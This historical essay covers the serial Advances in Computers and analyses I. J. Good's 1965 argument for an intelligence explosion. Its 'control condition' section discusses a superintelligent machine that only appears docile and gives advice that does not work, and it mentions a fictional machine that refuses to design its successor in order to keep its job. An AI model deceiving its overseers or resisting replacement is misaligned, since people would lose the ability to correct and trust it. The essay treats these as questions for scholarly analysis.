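# Advances in Computers and I. J. Good's 1965 Essay on the Ultraintelligent Machine

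## The serial: surveys of computing since 1960

*Advances in Computers* is a serial of long survey articles on computing. Academic Press published the first volume in 1960, and Elsevier publishes the serial today. Outside computer science, it is probably best known for one article in volume 6, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In it, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would set off an "intelligence explosion".

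Librarians call a publication a "serial" if it comes out in numbered volumes with no planned end. Journals are serials too, but a journal article usually reports one new result to people who already know the problem. A survey article explains the state of a whole subject: what people have tried, what worked, where the difficulties lie and what to read next. This takes space, and the articles in volume 1 run from 28 to 78 pages. Elsevier still offers authors "greater depth and breadth than journal articles usually allow" on its current page for *Advances in Computers*.

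Computing in 1960 was short of surveys because its branches had grown faster than anyone could follow. Machine translation, the use of computers to turn text from one language into another, is a good example. In volume 1, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that the world had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers on the problem in June 1952, and that they spent some ten thousand dollars that year. By the end of 1958 there were between 200 and 250, spending three million. Bar-Hillel knew of no critical evaluation in English of their progress. He thought one recent review was excellent but too short. Another relied on the research groups' own accounts, and he observed that such groups tend to overestimate their achievements.

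### The first volumes

The founding editor was Franz L. Alt, a mathematician born in Vienna in 1910. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Franz L. Alt* (1969), he worked in the applied mathematics division of the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, from 1948 to 1967. A library record of Academic Press' *Advances in Computers, Vol. 1* (1960) lists Andrew D. Booth and R. E. Meagher as his co-editors. By volume 3 of *Advances in Computers* (1962), his co-editor was Morris Rubinoff of the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia.

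The computer science bibliography dblp lists six articles in *Advances in Computers, Volume 1* (1960). C. C. Gotlieb opened with general-purpose programming for business, and Norman A. Phillips followed with numerical weather prediction, which uses the equations of atmospheric motion to forecast the weather. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote on translation, Arthur L. Samuel on programs that play games, and Richard Fatehchand on the machine recognition of spoken words. George W. Reitwiesner closed with the longest article, on binary arithmetic. Half the articles thus dealt with translating, playing games and understanding speech, tasks that people had until then done using their own intelligence.

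Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, wrote a survey critical of its subject. He had visited almost every major American group in the autumn of 1958, and he came away thinking that the quick early progress was misleading, because researchers had solved many problems but only the simplest ones. He criticized the goal of "fully automatic, high quality translation", by which he meant output as good as an experienced human translator's with no person correcting it. He accepted that a machine could produce rough translations unaided, or good ones with the help of a "post-editor" who corrected its output. But he denied that it could produce good translations unaided, and he offered what he called an almost full-fledged demonstration that it could not.

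The demonstration uses a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box, finally finds it, and is very happy. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do the same.

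Grammar can't distinguish the two meanings of "pen", since both are nouns that fit the slot. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had done much to start the field, had suggested that an ambiguous word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, for whom the author wrote the text, and that Weaver had simply carried it over to machines. To show how neighbouring words can mislead, he gave two more sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that looks only for associated words finds the same ones in both, so it chooses the writing tool twice and gets the second sentence wrong. A human reader can tell which meaning is right by knowing roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are.

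His colleagues' first reaction was always to ask why the machine could not be given that knowledge. He answered that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The facts that people know are in a sense infinite in number. Someone who knows that a room holds exactly eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all, and no one in 1960 had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

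Bar-Hillel admitted that sentences of this kind might be rare, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. He did not think this made the project workable, because if a translator is sometimes badly wrong, all of its output has to be checked. For the same reason he distrusted the field's slogan of "95%" accuracy. When the output reads smoothly, a reader has few clues about which 5% is wrong. He also warned against judging progress by counting the renderings that remain. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four has cut the total to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the job looks nearly done. He thought the remaining fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and that a few percent would always stay out of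 reach.

Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct sense of "pen" takes knowledge of the world, but it does not follow that the goal is impossible. His argument for impossibility depended on the fact that in 1960 nobody had a way to get such knowledge into a machine, and he himself wavered between calling the goal unattainable "altogether" and calling it out of the question for the foreseeable future. Present-day language models handle his sentence easily because they pick up what they need about boxes and playpens from enormous quantities of text, without anyone having to write the encyclopedia. His practical advice lasted longer than his proof. When Josselson (1971) brought the subject up to date for volume 11, in *Automatic Translation of Languages Since 1960*, he still treated machine translation as a symbiosis of man and machine.

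Samuel's article, "Programming Computers to Play Games", covered a more hopeful part of the field. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had explained in 1950 how one might program a computer to play chess, and Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had been working on checkers (draughts) since about the same time. A program of the type he built looks a few moves ahead and scores each position it reaches. The score is a weighted sum, *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ, where each *f* measures a feature of the board, such as the advantage in pieces or the freedom to move, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. The program works backwards from these scores, taking the highest available at each of its own turns and the lowest at each of its opponent's, and plays the move with the highest resulting score.

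Samuel mainly wanted the machine to find the weights for itself. *Arthur Samuel*, a tribute in *AI Magazine*, explains that checkers suited this well because a program's play is easy to compare with a person's. Checkers players also own many volumes of annotated games in which experts have marked good and bad moves. A program can use those games to adjust its weights until its choices agree with the experts' more often. The tribute credits Samuel with the best work on machine learning from 1949 to the late 1960s.

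Publicity exaggerated the program's achievement. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the foremost players in the country. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a history of the match on a University of Alberta site, notes that Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966 and that his tournament results never justified the billing. Beating a decent player was remarkable for 1962, but it was weaker evidence that machine intelligence was near than people supposed.

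The next volumes were also mixed. In volume 2 (1961), Kenneth Shoulders of the Stanford Research Institute wrote about microelectronics and the use of electron beams to make components far smaller than those then in use. Volume 3 covered satellite orbits, the sharing of one machine among several programs, and computers and the law. Balise reviewed it in *Physics Today* in July 1963 (*Advances in Computers, Volume 3*) and found the articles generally introductory but excellent as references, largely because of their bibliographies. According to Elsevier's description of volume 5, *Advances in Computers* (1964), the articles were chosen to give a balanced sample of the field and to emphasize the topics of most active interest at the time. The second aim presumably explains the inclusion of a long discussion by Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, of artificial intelligence and self-organization,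 in which a system develops order that no designer has laid down for it. The volume also included articles on election-night computing and on computers in the Soviet Union.

### Volume 6 and its two dates

The serial had therefore published serious discussion of thinking machines before Good's essay. The essay was the second of six articles in its volume, and dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965) lists them as follows.

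| Title | Author | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Information Retrieval | Walston | 1–30 |
| Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine | Good | 31–88 |
| Digital Training Devices | Wickman | 89–130 |
| Number Systems and Arithmetic | Garner | 131–194 |
| Considerations on Man Versus Machine for Space Probing | Bargellini | 195–227 |
| Data Collection and Reduction for Nuclear Particle Trace Detectors | Gelernter | 229–296 |

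Most of this is engineering. Claude Walston wrote about finding documents in large collections, Charles Wickman about computers in training equipment, and Harvey Garner about the ways a machine can represent numbers and calculate with them. Pier Bargellini compared people and instruments as explorers of space. Herbert Gelernter, who had earlier written a famous program for proving theorems in geometry, described how to collect and process the tracks that particles leave in detectors. In his 58 pages, Good instead speculated about a machine that did not exist, although the serial was meant to report on work already done.

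According to Elsevier's description of the volume, *Advances in Computers* (1966), Alt and Rubinoff, still the editors, included them because they were convinced that applying computers to "areas akin to human thinking" was among the most active frontiers of the time. The description names two such areas in the volume, information retrieval and ultraintelligent machines. The editors called this frontier "machine-aided cognition", a term they said they had borrowed from another environment. It probably came from Project MAC, a large computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, since "machine-aided cognition" was one of the readings of its initials. The term fits Walston's article better than Good's, because it describes a computer that helps people think, while Good had in mind a machine that would outthink them.

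Citations date the essay to either 1965 or 1966. A library record of Academic Press's *Advances in computers. Volume 6* and Virginia Tech's record of a reprint of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* both have a 1965 copyright date, and the bibliography dblp also gives 1965. Elsevier dates the volume January 1, 1966. Crossref, the registry where publishers deposit the details of their articles, also gives 1966, and many other databases copy from it.

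The sources also disagree about other volumes. dblp's index of *Advances in Computers* dates volume 4 to 1963 and volume 9 to 1968, while Elsevier dates them to 1964 and 1969. Elsevier's dates for the old volumes appear to be partly filler. It assigns volumes 4 and 5 to the same day, January 1, 1964, and its page for volume 1 (1960) gives both January 1 and June 28. If Academic Press printed volume 6 late in 1965 and sold it from early 1966, that would explain both years, but this is a guess. The copyright line is firmer evidence, and it supports 1965.

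### From Academic Press to Elsevier

Marshall C. Yovits had joined Alt and Rubinoff as a third editor of *Advances in Computers* by volume 11 (1971). Yovits was editing alone by volume 26 (1987), and Marvin Zelkowitz of the University of Maryland had taken over by volume 40 (1995). The publisher's name changed from Academic Press in volume 55 (2001) to Elsevier in volume 56 (2002), according to the University of Maryland list of contents that Zelkowitz kept for volumes 46 to 77. Ali R. Hurson and Atif Memon edited volume 86 (2012). Elsevier's page now lists Hurson, of the Missouri University of Science and Technology, as editor of the serial.

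For volume 52, the *40th Anniversary Volume* (2000), Zelkowitz commissioned new articles on the six topics of volume 1 and asked whether progress had been as fast as people had expected. Sergei Nirenburg and Yorick Wilks wrote on translation, and Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program was by then the world's strongest checkers player, wrote on games. An article on embedded microprocessors replaced the original one on binary arithmetic. Judging by their titles, no articles in volumes 46 to 77 were about ultraintelligent machines, Good's subject, though volume 65 (2005) has a general survey of artificial intelligence by Adrian Hopgood.

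The pace of publication has increased. According to dblp's index, the serial took from 1960 to 1988 to reach volume 27, with no volumes in 1969, 1973 or 1974. From 2016 to 2023 it published four volumes a year.

The volumes have also generally become narrower. dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 24* (1985) still covers topics from the cost of software projects to the history of computer science teaching. Themes begin to appear in titles in the early 2000s, with "Information Repositories" for volume 57, *Advances in Computers* (2003). Volume 68 (2006) is all computational biology, volume 71 (2007) all nanotechnology and volume 72 (2008) all high-performance computing. Mixed volumes continued to appear, however. dblp's *Advances in Computers, Volume 116* (2020) has a chapter on teaching graduate students to review papers and another on a system for evaluating algorithms.

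Most recent volumes have a theme and their own guest editors. The 2025 volumes listed in OverDrive, a library lending catalogue, include one on computer-aided diagnosis, edited by Abhishek Gupta, Bala Chakravarthy Neelapu and a colleague, and one on post-quantum cryptography (codes that should withstand quantum computers), edited by Kavita Saini and B. B. Gupta. OverDrive also lists a 2026 volume on quantum machine learning, edited by Shiho Kim and Ganesh Chandra Deka.

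Volume 142, *AI, Blockchain and Social Network on Urban Crisis Management*, came out on March 26, 2026. It has six editors, Pushan Kumar Dutta first among them, and 25 chapters, a large change from the earlier format of six specialists with fifty pages each. Its theme is the use of digital technology in city disasters, but the chapters follow it loosely. The first is about nutrient recovery from livestock effluent, and the third is about diffusion in fluids for oil recovery. Elsevier has announced volume 146, *Ensuring AI-enabled Zero Trust Security for Smart City and Healthcare Applications*, for April 1, 2027, with S. Krishnaveni, Pethuru Raj and three others as editors.

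## Good's essay and its argument, 1962 to 1965

Irving John Good, known as Jack, was a statistician who had spent most of his working life on secret government projects. He was born in London in 1916 and took a doctorate in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 1941. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) recounts that he then joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He worked under Alan Turing on the German navy's Enigma cipher, and from 1943 under the mathematician Max Newman on a teleprinter cipher. Turing taught him the Bayesian approach to statistics, in which a probability is a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in. After the war Good lectured at Manchester for three years, then spent eleven more in signals intelligence and three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. By 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory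 in Berkshire. His readers then knew nothing of his wartime work, which he began to discuss only in 1976.

### From talks to print

Good probably wrote most of the essay in 1963, before he had the Oxford post. In a footnote to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he traces it to two talks. He gave the first in October 1962, at a conference on "biocommunications" at the University of California's Neuropsychiatric Institute in Los Angeles, and the second in January 1963, at the winter meetings of the IEEE, the American electrical engineers' society. He completed a first draft in April 1963 and a "slightly amended" version in May 1964. According to Zabell, Good was a consultant from 1962 to 1964 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US organization that does research for the Defense Department, and in the footnote he thanks Euthie Anthony of that institute for the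 typing. Someone updated the references later, since they include an article by Good due out in 1965.

Good had described the essay's central idea earlier, in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The essay cites this lecture for the intelligence explosion, along with his 1951 book review and his 1962 chapter on the social implications of artificial intelligence. All three works are his own, which fits his complaint that people seldom made the point outside science fiction.

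Good argued that the share of speculation needs to be highest in the early stages of any endeavour, and that the design of an ultraintelligent machine was at such a stage. He expected that nobody would draw up plans for one until many people had "talked big" and others had "built small". He offered no blueprint and described his conclusions as primarily opinions.

### The steps of the argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up three sentences near the start of the essay, most of which is about the brain, memory and meaning. It has five steps:

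1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

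In a book excerpt on Gizmodo, James Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof". It is simple, but it holds as a proof only until partway through step 3.

The early steps of the argument work because Good's definition is so demanding. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics but hopeless at engineering would not count as ultraintelligent, so any machine that does count must be better than every human at designing machines. The demanding definition also makes an ultraintelligent machine harder to build, and Good didn't need it to be so broad. A machine that far surpassed people at designing machines, but could not write a decent poem, might start the same process.

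The word "better" in step 3 is ambiguous. If it means better than any machine that a single person could design, the step follows from the definition. But an explosion requires a machine that can design something better than itself, and the definition does not guarantee that. One possible argument for it is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and this machine is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a better machine than they did.

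This argument would be convincing if one person had designed the first machine, but Good expected many people to contribute to building it. His comparison with "any man however clever" is only with individuals. A machine could be better at design than each of a thousand engineers and still get less done in a year than all of them working together, because they can divide up the work, try different approaches at once and catch one another's mistakes. The machine might overtake the group if it also worked a thousand times as fast as a person, or if its owners could afford a thousand copies, but these claims about speed and cost need separate evidence.

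Step 4 also needs an assumption about the size of the gains. Suppose that a single number could measure intelligence, and write *I*₁ for the first ultraintelligent machine, *I*₂ for the machine it designs, and so on. If every machine can design a better one, it follows only that *I*ₙ₊₁ > *I*ₙ for each *n*. Let *I*₁ be 100, and let the gains be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, halving each time. Every machine is then better than its designer, but none reaches 120. If each machine is instead 10% better than its designer, fifty rounds of redesign produce a machine more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first.

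The time each round takes matters too. If the gains stay at 10%, but the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the tenth arrives after 1,023 years, with a machine about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. That is too slow to be an explosion. So Good needed two further premises, that the gains would not shrink too quickly and that the work would not slow down too much. He defended neither when he wrote "unquestionably". The other half of step 4, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, is much safer, because the definition already puts the first machine far ahead of any person.

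Even a machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good raised this problem himself, citing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this insuperable, even if machines can be egotistical, since the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". This addresses the motive in the story, provided that the machine regards its unrecognizable later self as the one that keeps the job. For a machine with no interest in improvement, Good would have to assume that its owners would order it to improve and that it would obey.

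### The control condition

Obedience comes into the argument only at step 5. The control condition applies only to the claim that people need make no further inventions. On Good's account, the explosion follows whether or not the machine is docile. If it isn't docile, people would still have to invent at least a way to control it, without its help.

The condition is also odd because Good relies on the machine itself for the method of control. People could use its advice only if they already had reason to trust it. A machine that only seemed docile might give instructions that did not work, and people would have difficulty finding the flaw because the machine would reason better than they did. So they would have to make the machine docile, or at least honest, before they asked it anything. The 1958 lecture had addressed this point more directly by telling the designers to give the machines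 an aim.

Good's condition of docility covers only the first machine. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use. People would stay in control only if each machine passed its docility on to a more intelligent successor, or if every generation gave them sound advice, and the first machine's docility guarantees neither.

History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the argument but omits the condition, ending the last sentence at "need ever make" with a full stop where Good had a comma. Good also omitted the condition in his conclusions, where he repeated that the machine would be the last invention people need make and gave the intelligence explosion as the reason.

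### Bowden's objection

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, who had edited an early British book on computers, said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. A speaker at the IEEE meetings made a similar point. Good took these remarks as evidence that "highly intelligent people can overlook the 'intelligence explosion.'"

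Good agreed that a machine capable only of ordinary intellectual work would not be worth its price. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Human reproduction cannot produce that level of intelligence, so Bowden's comparison would no longer apply.

Good gave no derivation of the factor of two. He may have assumed that twice the money buys twice the parts, but his essay contains a reason to doubt that parts are enough. Good reported an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human. He commented that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent, which reads as a joke, though he cited an article of his own for it.

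The exact factor matters less than it seems, because if an ultraintelligent machine is worth as much as Good believed, it would be a bargain at ten or a hundred times the cost of an ordinary one. His argument does need the assumption that money is the main obstacle, so that whoever can build a machine as clever as a person already knows most of what it takes to build one far cleverer. If building the cleverer machine instead depends on a discovery that nobody has made, doubling the budget may buy only a larger machine of ordinary intelligence. The same assumption affects step 4, since someone who thinks that doubling the cost is enough to get from ordinary intelligence to ultraintelligence will expect the later gains to be large as well.

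### What the machine would be worth

Since the machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate a reasonable budget. C. F. Carter had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100 billion, and Good used this sum as a unit, the "keynes". An ultraintelligent machine would by definition surpass Keynes at everything he did, so it should be worth far more. Good suggested that a megakeynes, or a million keynes, "might not be extravagant", because the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

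Good then estimated that, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. This implies ten billion neurons, the figure he had given for the whole brain in the IBM lecture. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes, which is £100 million, or $280 million at the exchange rate of the time. That was less than 0.3 percent of the estimated cost, and he remarked that even this might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

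Good notes that one definition of rationality is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. By that rule, the smaller budget is easy to justify. If the machine is worth a megakeynes (£10¹⁷) and the budget is a millikeynes (£10⁸), the project breaks even when *p* × 10¹⁷ = 10⁸, where *p* is the chance that the money produces the machine. This gives *p* = 10⁻⁹, or one in a thousand million. The figure Good gave is unclear, because the online transcription of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* has "108" with a note to check the superscript. If he wrote 10⁻⁸, he was asking for a chance ten times better than break-even.

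The machine's estimated value is large enough to justify almost any budget, but it is also the least certain number in the calculation. Good admitted that even "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might have negative value, because the human race might become redundant. "Redundant" is milder than "extermination", the word he used in his 1958 lecture, but the possibility is still enough to undermine the calculation.

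Suppose that a finished machine turns out well with probability *q*, and that a bad outcome does as much harm as a good one does good. The expected value of the project is then *p* × (2*q* − 1) megakeynes, minus the budget. If *q* is 0.6, the break-even chance rises only fivefold, to five in a thousand million. If *q* is below one half, the expected value is negative whatever the budget, and a higher chance of building the machine lowers it further. A funder can use Good's calculation to find how small a chance of success is acceptable, but would first need to know whether success is desirable.

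Good also wondered whether a machine could feel pain, especially if it contained chemical artificial neurons, and whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it became obsolete. The essay cites earlier discussions by Good and the philosopher Michael Scriven but does not try to settle either ethical question. Both would be pressing if the rest of his argument was right. He intended to teach the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as one teaches a child, which raises the question of whether negative reinforcement would hurt it. In an intelligence explosion every machine would soon become obsolete, so the question of dismantling would recur with each generation. He expected people to fear and respect the machines, "and perhaps even" to love them. He knew that some readers would find all this fanciful, but said that it seemed real and urgent to him.

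### Survival and the case for haste

The essay's first sentence contains none of this doubt: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." It is strange that two pages later Good writes that the same machine might make people redundant. The two statements are compatible if Good thought people would probably not last long without it. For example, if the human race had a 10% chance of surviving without the machine and a 50% chance with it, building it would be the right choice even though it might well end badly.

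But Good gave little support for such a low figure without the machine. He wrote that machines would create social problems and might be able to solve them, as well as those created "by microbes and men", which suggests disease and war. He gave his first talk in the month of the Cuban missile crisis, so he may have been thinking of nuclear war in particular.

The word "early" needs a separate defence, because haste conflicts with the control condition. Waiting exposes people to whatever danger Good had in mind, but it also gives them time to learn how to make the machine docile. Suppose they have a 50% chance of making it docile if they build it now, and a 70% chance if they work on the problem for ten more years. If the danger of a fatal catastrophe is 1% a year, they have about a 90% chance of surviving the decade, so waiting gives them a 63% chance of surviving and having a docile machine,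 which is better than building now. If the danger is 5% a year, that chance drops to 42%, and building now is better. Good estimated neither the yearly danger nor how much people would learn by waiting.

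## The machine Good expected, and his forecast for before 2000

Most of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is about how the machine might work. Good thought its designers would have to learn more about the brain, thought, or both. He expected the first one to be largely an artificial neural net, a network of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. The idea came partly from consulting for IBM. He spent a few weeks there in 1958 and 1959, partly to evaluate the Perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's neural network for recognizing simple visual patterns, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* quotes Good's later recollection that he had thought neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

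### A machine with billions of parts at work

A computer of the early 1960s did roughly one thing at a time. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by about 1980, and he put their eventual speed advantage over the brain at about a million. But the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about five billion neurons by his figure, and they can all work at once. A computer doing one thing at a time would therefore be about five thousand times too slow, even if it could do a neuron's whole job in one pulse. It couldn't, because each neuron has thousands of synapses, the junctions where it receives signals from other neurons. Good therefore thought it "fairly probable" that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at the same time.

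Good saw a gap in this argument. Neurons are unreliable, so much of the brain's activity may be duplication that a machine with reliable parts could do without. He therefore allowed that a conventional design might be enough, though he still disliked the waste of buying a huge number of components and keeping most of them idle.

Five billion units with thousands of connections each would need trillions of wires. Good suggested giving many of the units a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine. Two neighbouring units would be connected if one was tuned to the other's frequency, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. The net would also have an ordinary computer for formal calculations and a large, slower system for retrieving information, since these would add little to the total cost.

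### Assemblies and what they leave behind

Good used the cell assembly, an idea the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949, to explain how such a net could hold a thought. A cell assembly is a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second, suppressing most other activity in the cortex. Each assembly represents one element of thought, such as a word or a familiar phrase. Good guessed that an assembly takes up about a thirtieth of the cortex, so each neuron must belong to a great many assemblies.

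If an assembly lasts only half a second, something else must retain what a person was just thinking. Good extended Hebb's theory with the subassembly, a smaller and more tightly connected group within the assembly that stays active after the rest has stopped, typically for about ten seconds. Two ideas are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies. When an assembly breaks up, the subassemblies that are still active excite the other assemblies they belong to. Together with the latest input from the senses, they help determine which assembly fires next.

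Good's example was a person reciting the digits of π, with one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. In 3.14159265, the first 1 comes before a 4 and the second before a 5, so the current digit alone doesn't determine the next. The last six digits are enough if no run of six occurs twice in the stretch the person has memorized. For instance, 5 comes after 415926. If each digit's subassemblies die out one after another, the ones still active record which digits came recently and in what order.

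The psychologist Peter Milner had pointed out a serious flaw in Hebb's original theory. Without inhibition, activity would spread until a single assembly filled the whole cortex. Milner proposed that neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good preferred a central control that would inhibit the inactive parts of the cortex more strongly as total activity rose. He based this idea on the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield's theory that an older region deep in the brain governs the cortex.

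All this was conjecture, and Good offered little evidence that favoured subassemblies over other explanations. He conceded that another of Milner's ideas might be enough without them. Milner thought that neurons stimulated too little to fire would stay "primed" for a few seconds, making a recent assembly easier to revive.

### Recall as a problem in probability

Good thought recall was the most nearly magical feature of human memory. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer could already store that many. The difficulty was finding the right one quickly. He compared the problem to a library search, in which a customer supplies a few index terms and the system ranks the documents by how likely each is to be the one wanted. A person trying to remember a name uses clues in the same way.

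Let *D* be the document or memory and *W*₁, *W*₂, …, *W*ₘ the clues. If the clues are independent, then

log *P*(*D* given all the clues) = log *P*(*D*) + *I*(*D* : *W*₁) + *I*(*D* : *W*₂) + … + *I*(*D* : *W*ₘ)

*P*(*D*) is the probability of *D* before any clue. Good defined *I*(*D* : *W*), the information that *W* gives about *D*, as the logarithm of the factor by which the clue *W* multiplies *D*'s probability. If *D* starts at 1 in 1,000 and each of two clues multiplies its probability by 10, the sum in base-10 logarithms is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, or a probability of 1 in 10.

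The formula is Bayes' theorem in a form that suits a neural net, because a net can add up signals. Good suggested that the strength of the link from the central control to an assembly might represent the first term, and that shared subassemblies might represent the information from each clue.

Independence is a strong condition, because the clues must be independent both in general and in the cases where *D* is the right answer. Four clues as strong as those in the example would raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 10, which is impossible, so four such clues cannot be independent in both senses. Real clues overlap: someone who has already said "ferry" adds little by saying "boat". Good's full formula adds terms to correct for overlaps between pairs of clues, between triples and so on. But a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, and Good thought it impractical to collect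 enough text to estimate the terms for all of them by counting.

People manage with less data because they generalize. Someone who associates "bus" with "fare" can also associate "ferry" with "fare" without having seen the two words together. Good wanted the machine to form "clumps" of related words, and considered this one of the most vital problems in its design. One method he sketched starts with a table of how often each index term occurs in each document. It calculates a list of numbers for every term and every document, and measures how relevant a term is to a document by the correlation between their lists. He warned that this would take an enormous amount of calculation. Researchers developed a closely related method, latent semantic analysis, in the late 1980s, and today's language models also represent words as long lists of numbers.

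### How it would learn

Good proposed a learning rule for the connections. Each connection has one of a fixed set of strengths, with a small chance of dropping one step if it goes unused for a certain time and a small chance of rising one step if it helps to activate or inhibit a unit. He supposed that in the brain a strong connection is more likely to drop and less likely to rise than a weak one, which keeps the connections from all ending up at full strength.

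The element of chance protects old memories. If each active connection has a 1 in 100 chance of being strengthened, an assembly with a million of them strengthens about ten thousand each time it fires. That reinforces the assembly a little and leaves the other 990,000 connections unchanged, which protects the other assemblies that use them. Good thought that if every connection changed after every use, the strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful.

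A human teacher would decide what to reward and punish. Good thought that teaching would be easier if the machine were something of a robot, perhaps with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because a robot's activity is concrete. The machine would also need a good command of ordinary language, so that the instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. But he expected the hardest part to come before language. He found a baby's ability to get to know objects and sounds more remarkable than anything that comes later in its intellectual development. If that was right, he wrote, most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

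### The forecast and its grounds

In his conclusions, Good judged it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". He gave reasons for optimism about hardware, money and design, but no calculation for the date.

Good had high hopes for hardware in the essay, though lower than in 1962. The IEEE Computer Society quotes his speculation from that year that computers would reach ten billion pulses a second by 1978, and that a million units might then be enough to model the cortex. In the essay he expected a tenth of that speed by 1980.

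Good hoped cooperation between people and computers would help to raise the money. Computers are fast and accurate at routine calculation, and people have more imagination, so a chess player with a computer could already do better than one without. He expected that by about 1980 the achievements of such partnerships would encourage large grants, leaving twenty years to build the machine. He also thought money could make up for a lack of ingenuity. A well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, but a much less carefully designed one with 10¹³ might do equally well.

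The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. One reason was that the hardware came late. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million cycles a second, and commercial processors didn't reach a billion until 2000. Good's figures imply that a neuron can pulse about a thousand times a second, so five billion neurons could produce five trillion pulses a second. In the late 1990s, Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave 1.5 trillion operations a second as the top speed of a computer. That is too slow to match the neurons even at one operation per pulse, and each pulse may affect thousands of synapses.

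Large grants arrived in the early 1980s, most famously for Japan's Fifth Generation project, which concentrated on programs for logical reasoning. No one built neural nets on anything like the scale Good wanted until the twenty-first century.

One failed forecast at odds only a little better than even is weak evidence against the forecaster. If Good meant 60%, he gave a 40% chance to what happened, while a sceptic who gave the machine a 5% chance would have given that outcome 95%. By the Bayesian method Good favoured, the outcome supports the sceptic over him by a factor of 95/40, or about 2.4. His failure to show how he arrived at the date is a more serious weakness, because readers can only guess which assumption was wrong.

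### Second thoughts

Good at first kept to a similar timetable, suggesting in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades, apparently in about 1993 or 1994. He now emphasized its dangers as much as its promise and proposed an association to deal with those dangers. He also mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace", based on computerized cooperation between countries.

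Good later conceded, at least in jest, that progress had been slower than he expected. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how neural networks could grow by themselves. By the mid-1990s, Good wished that Clarke had written "1990s" instead.

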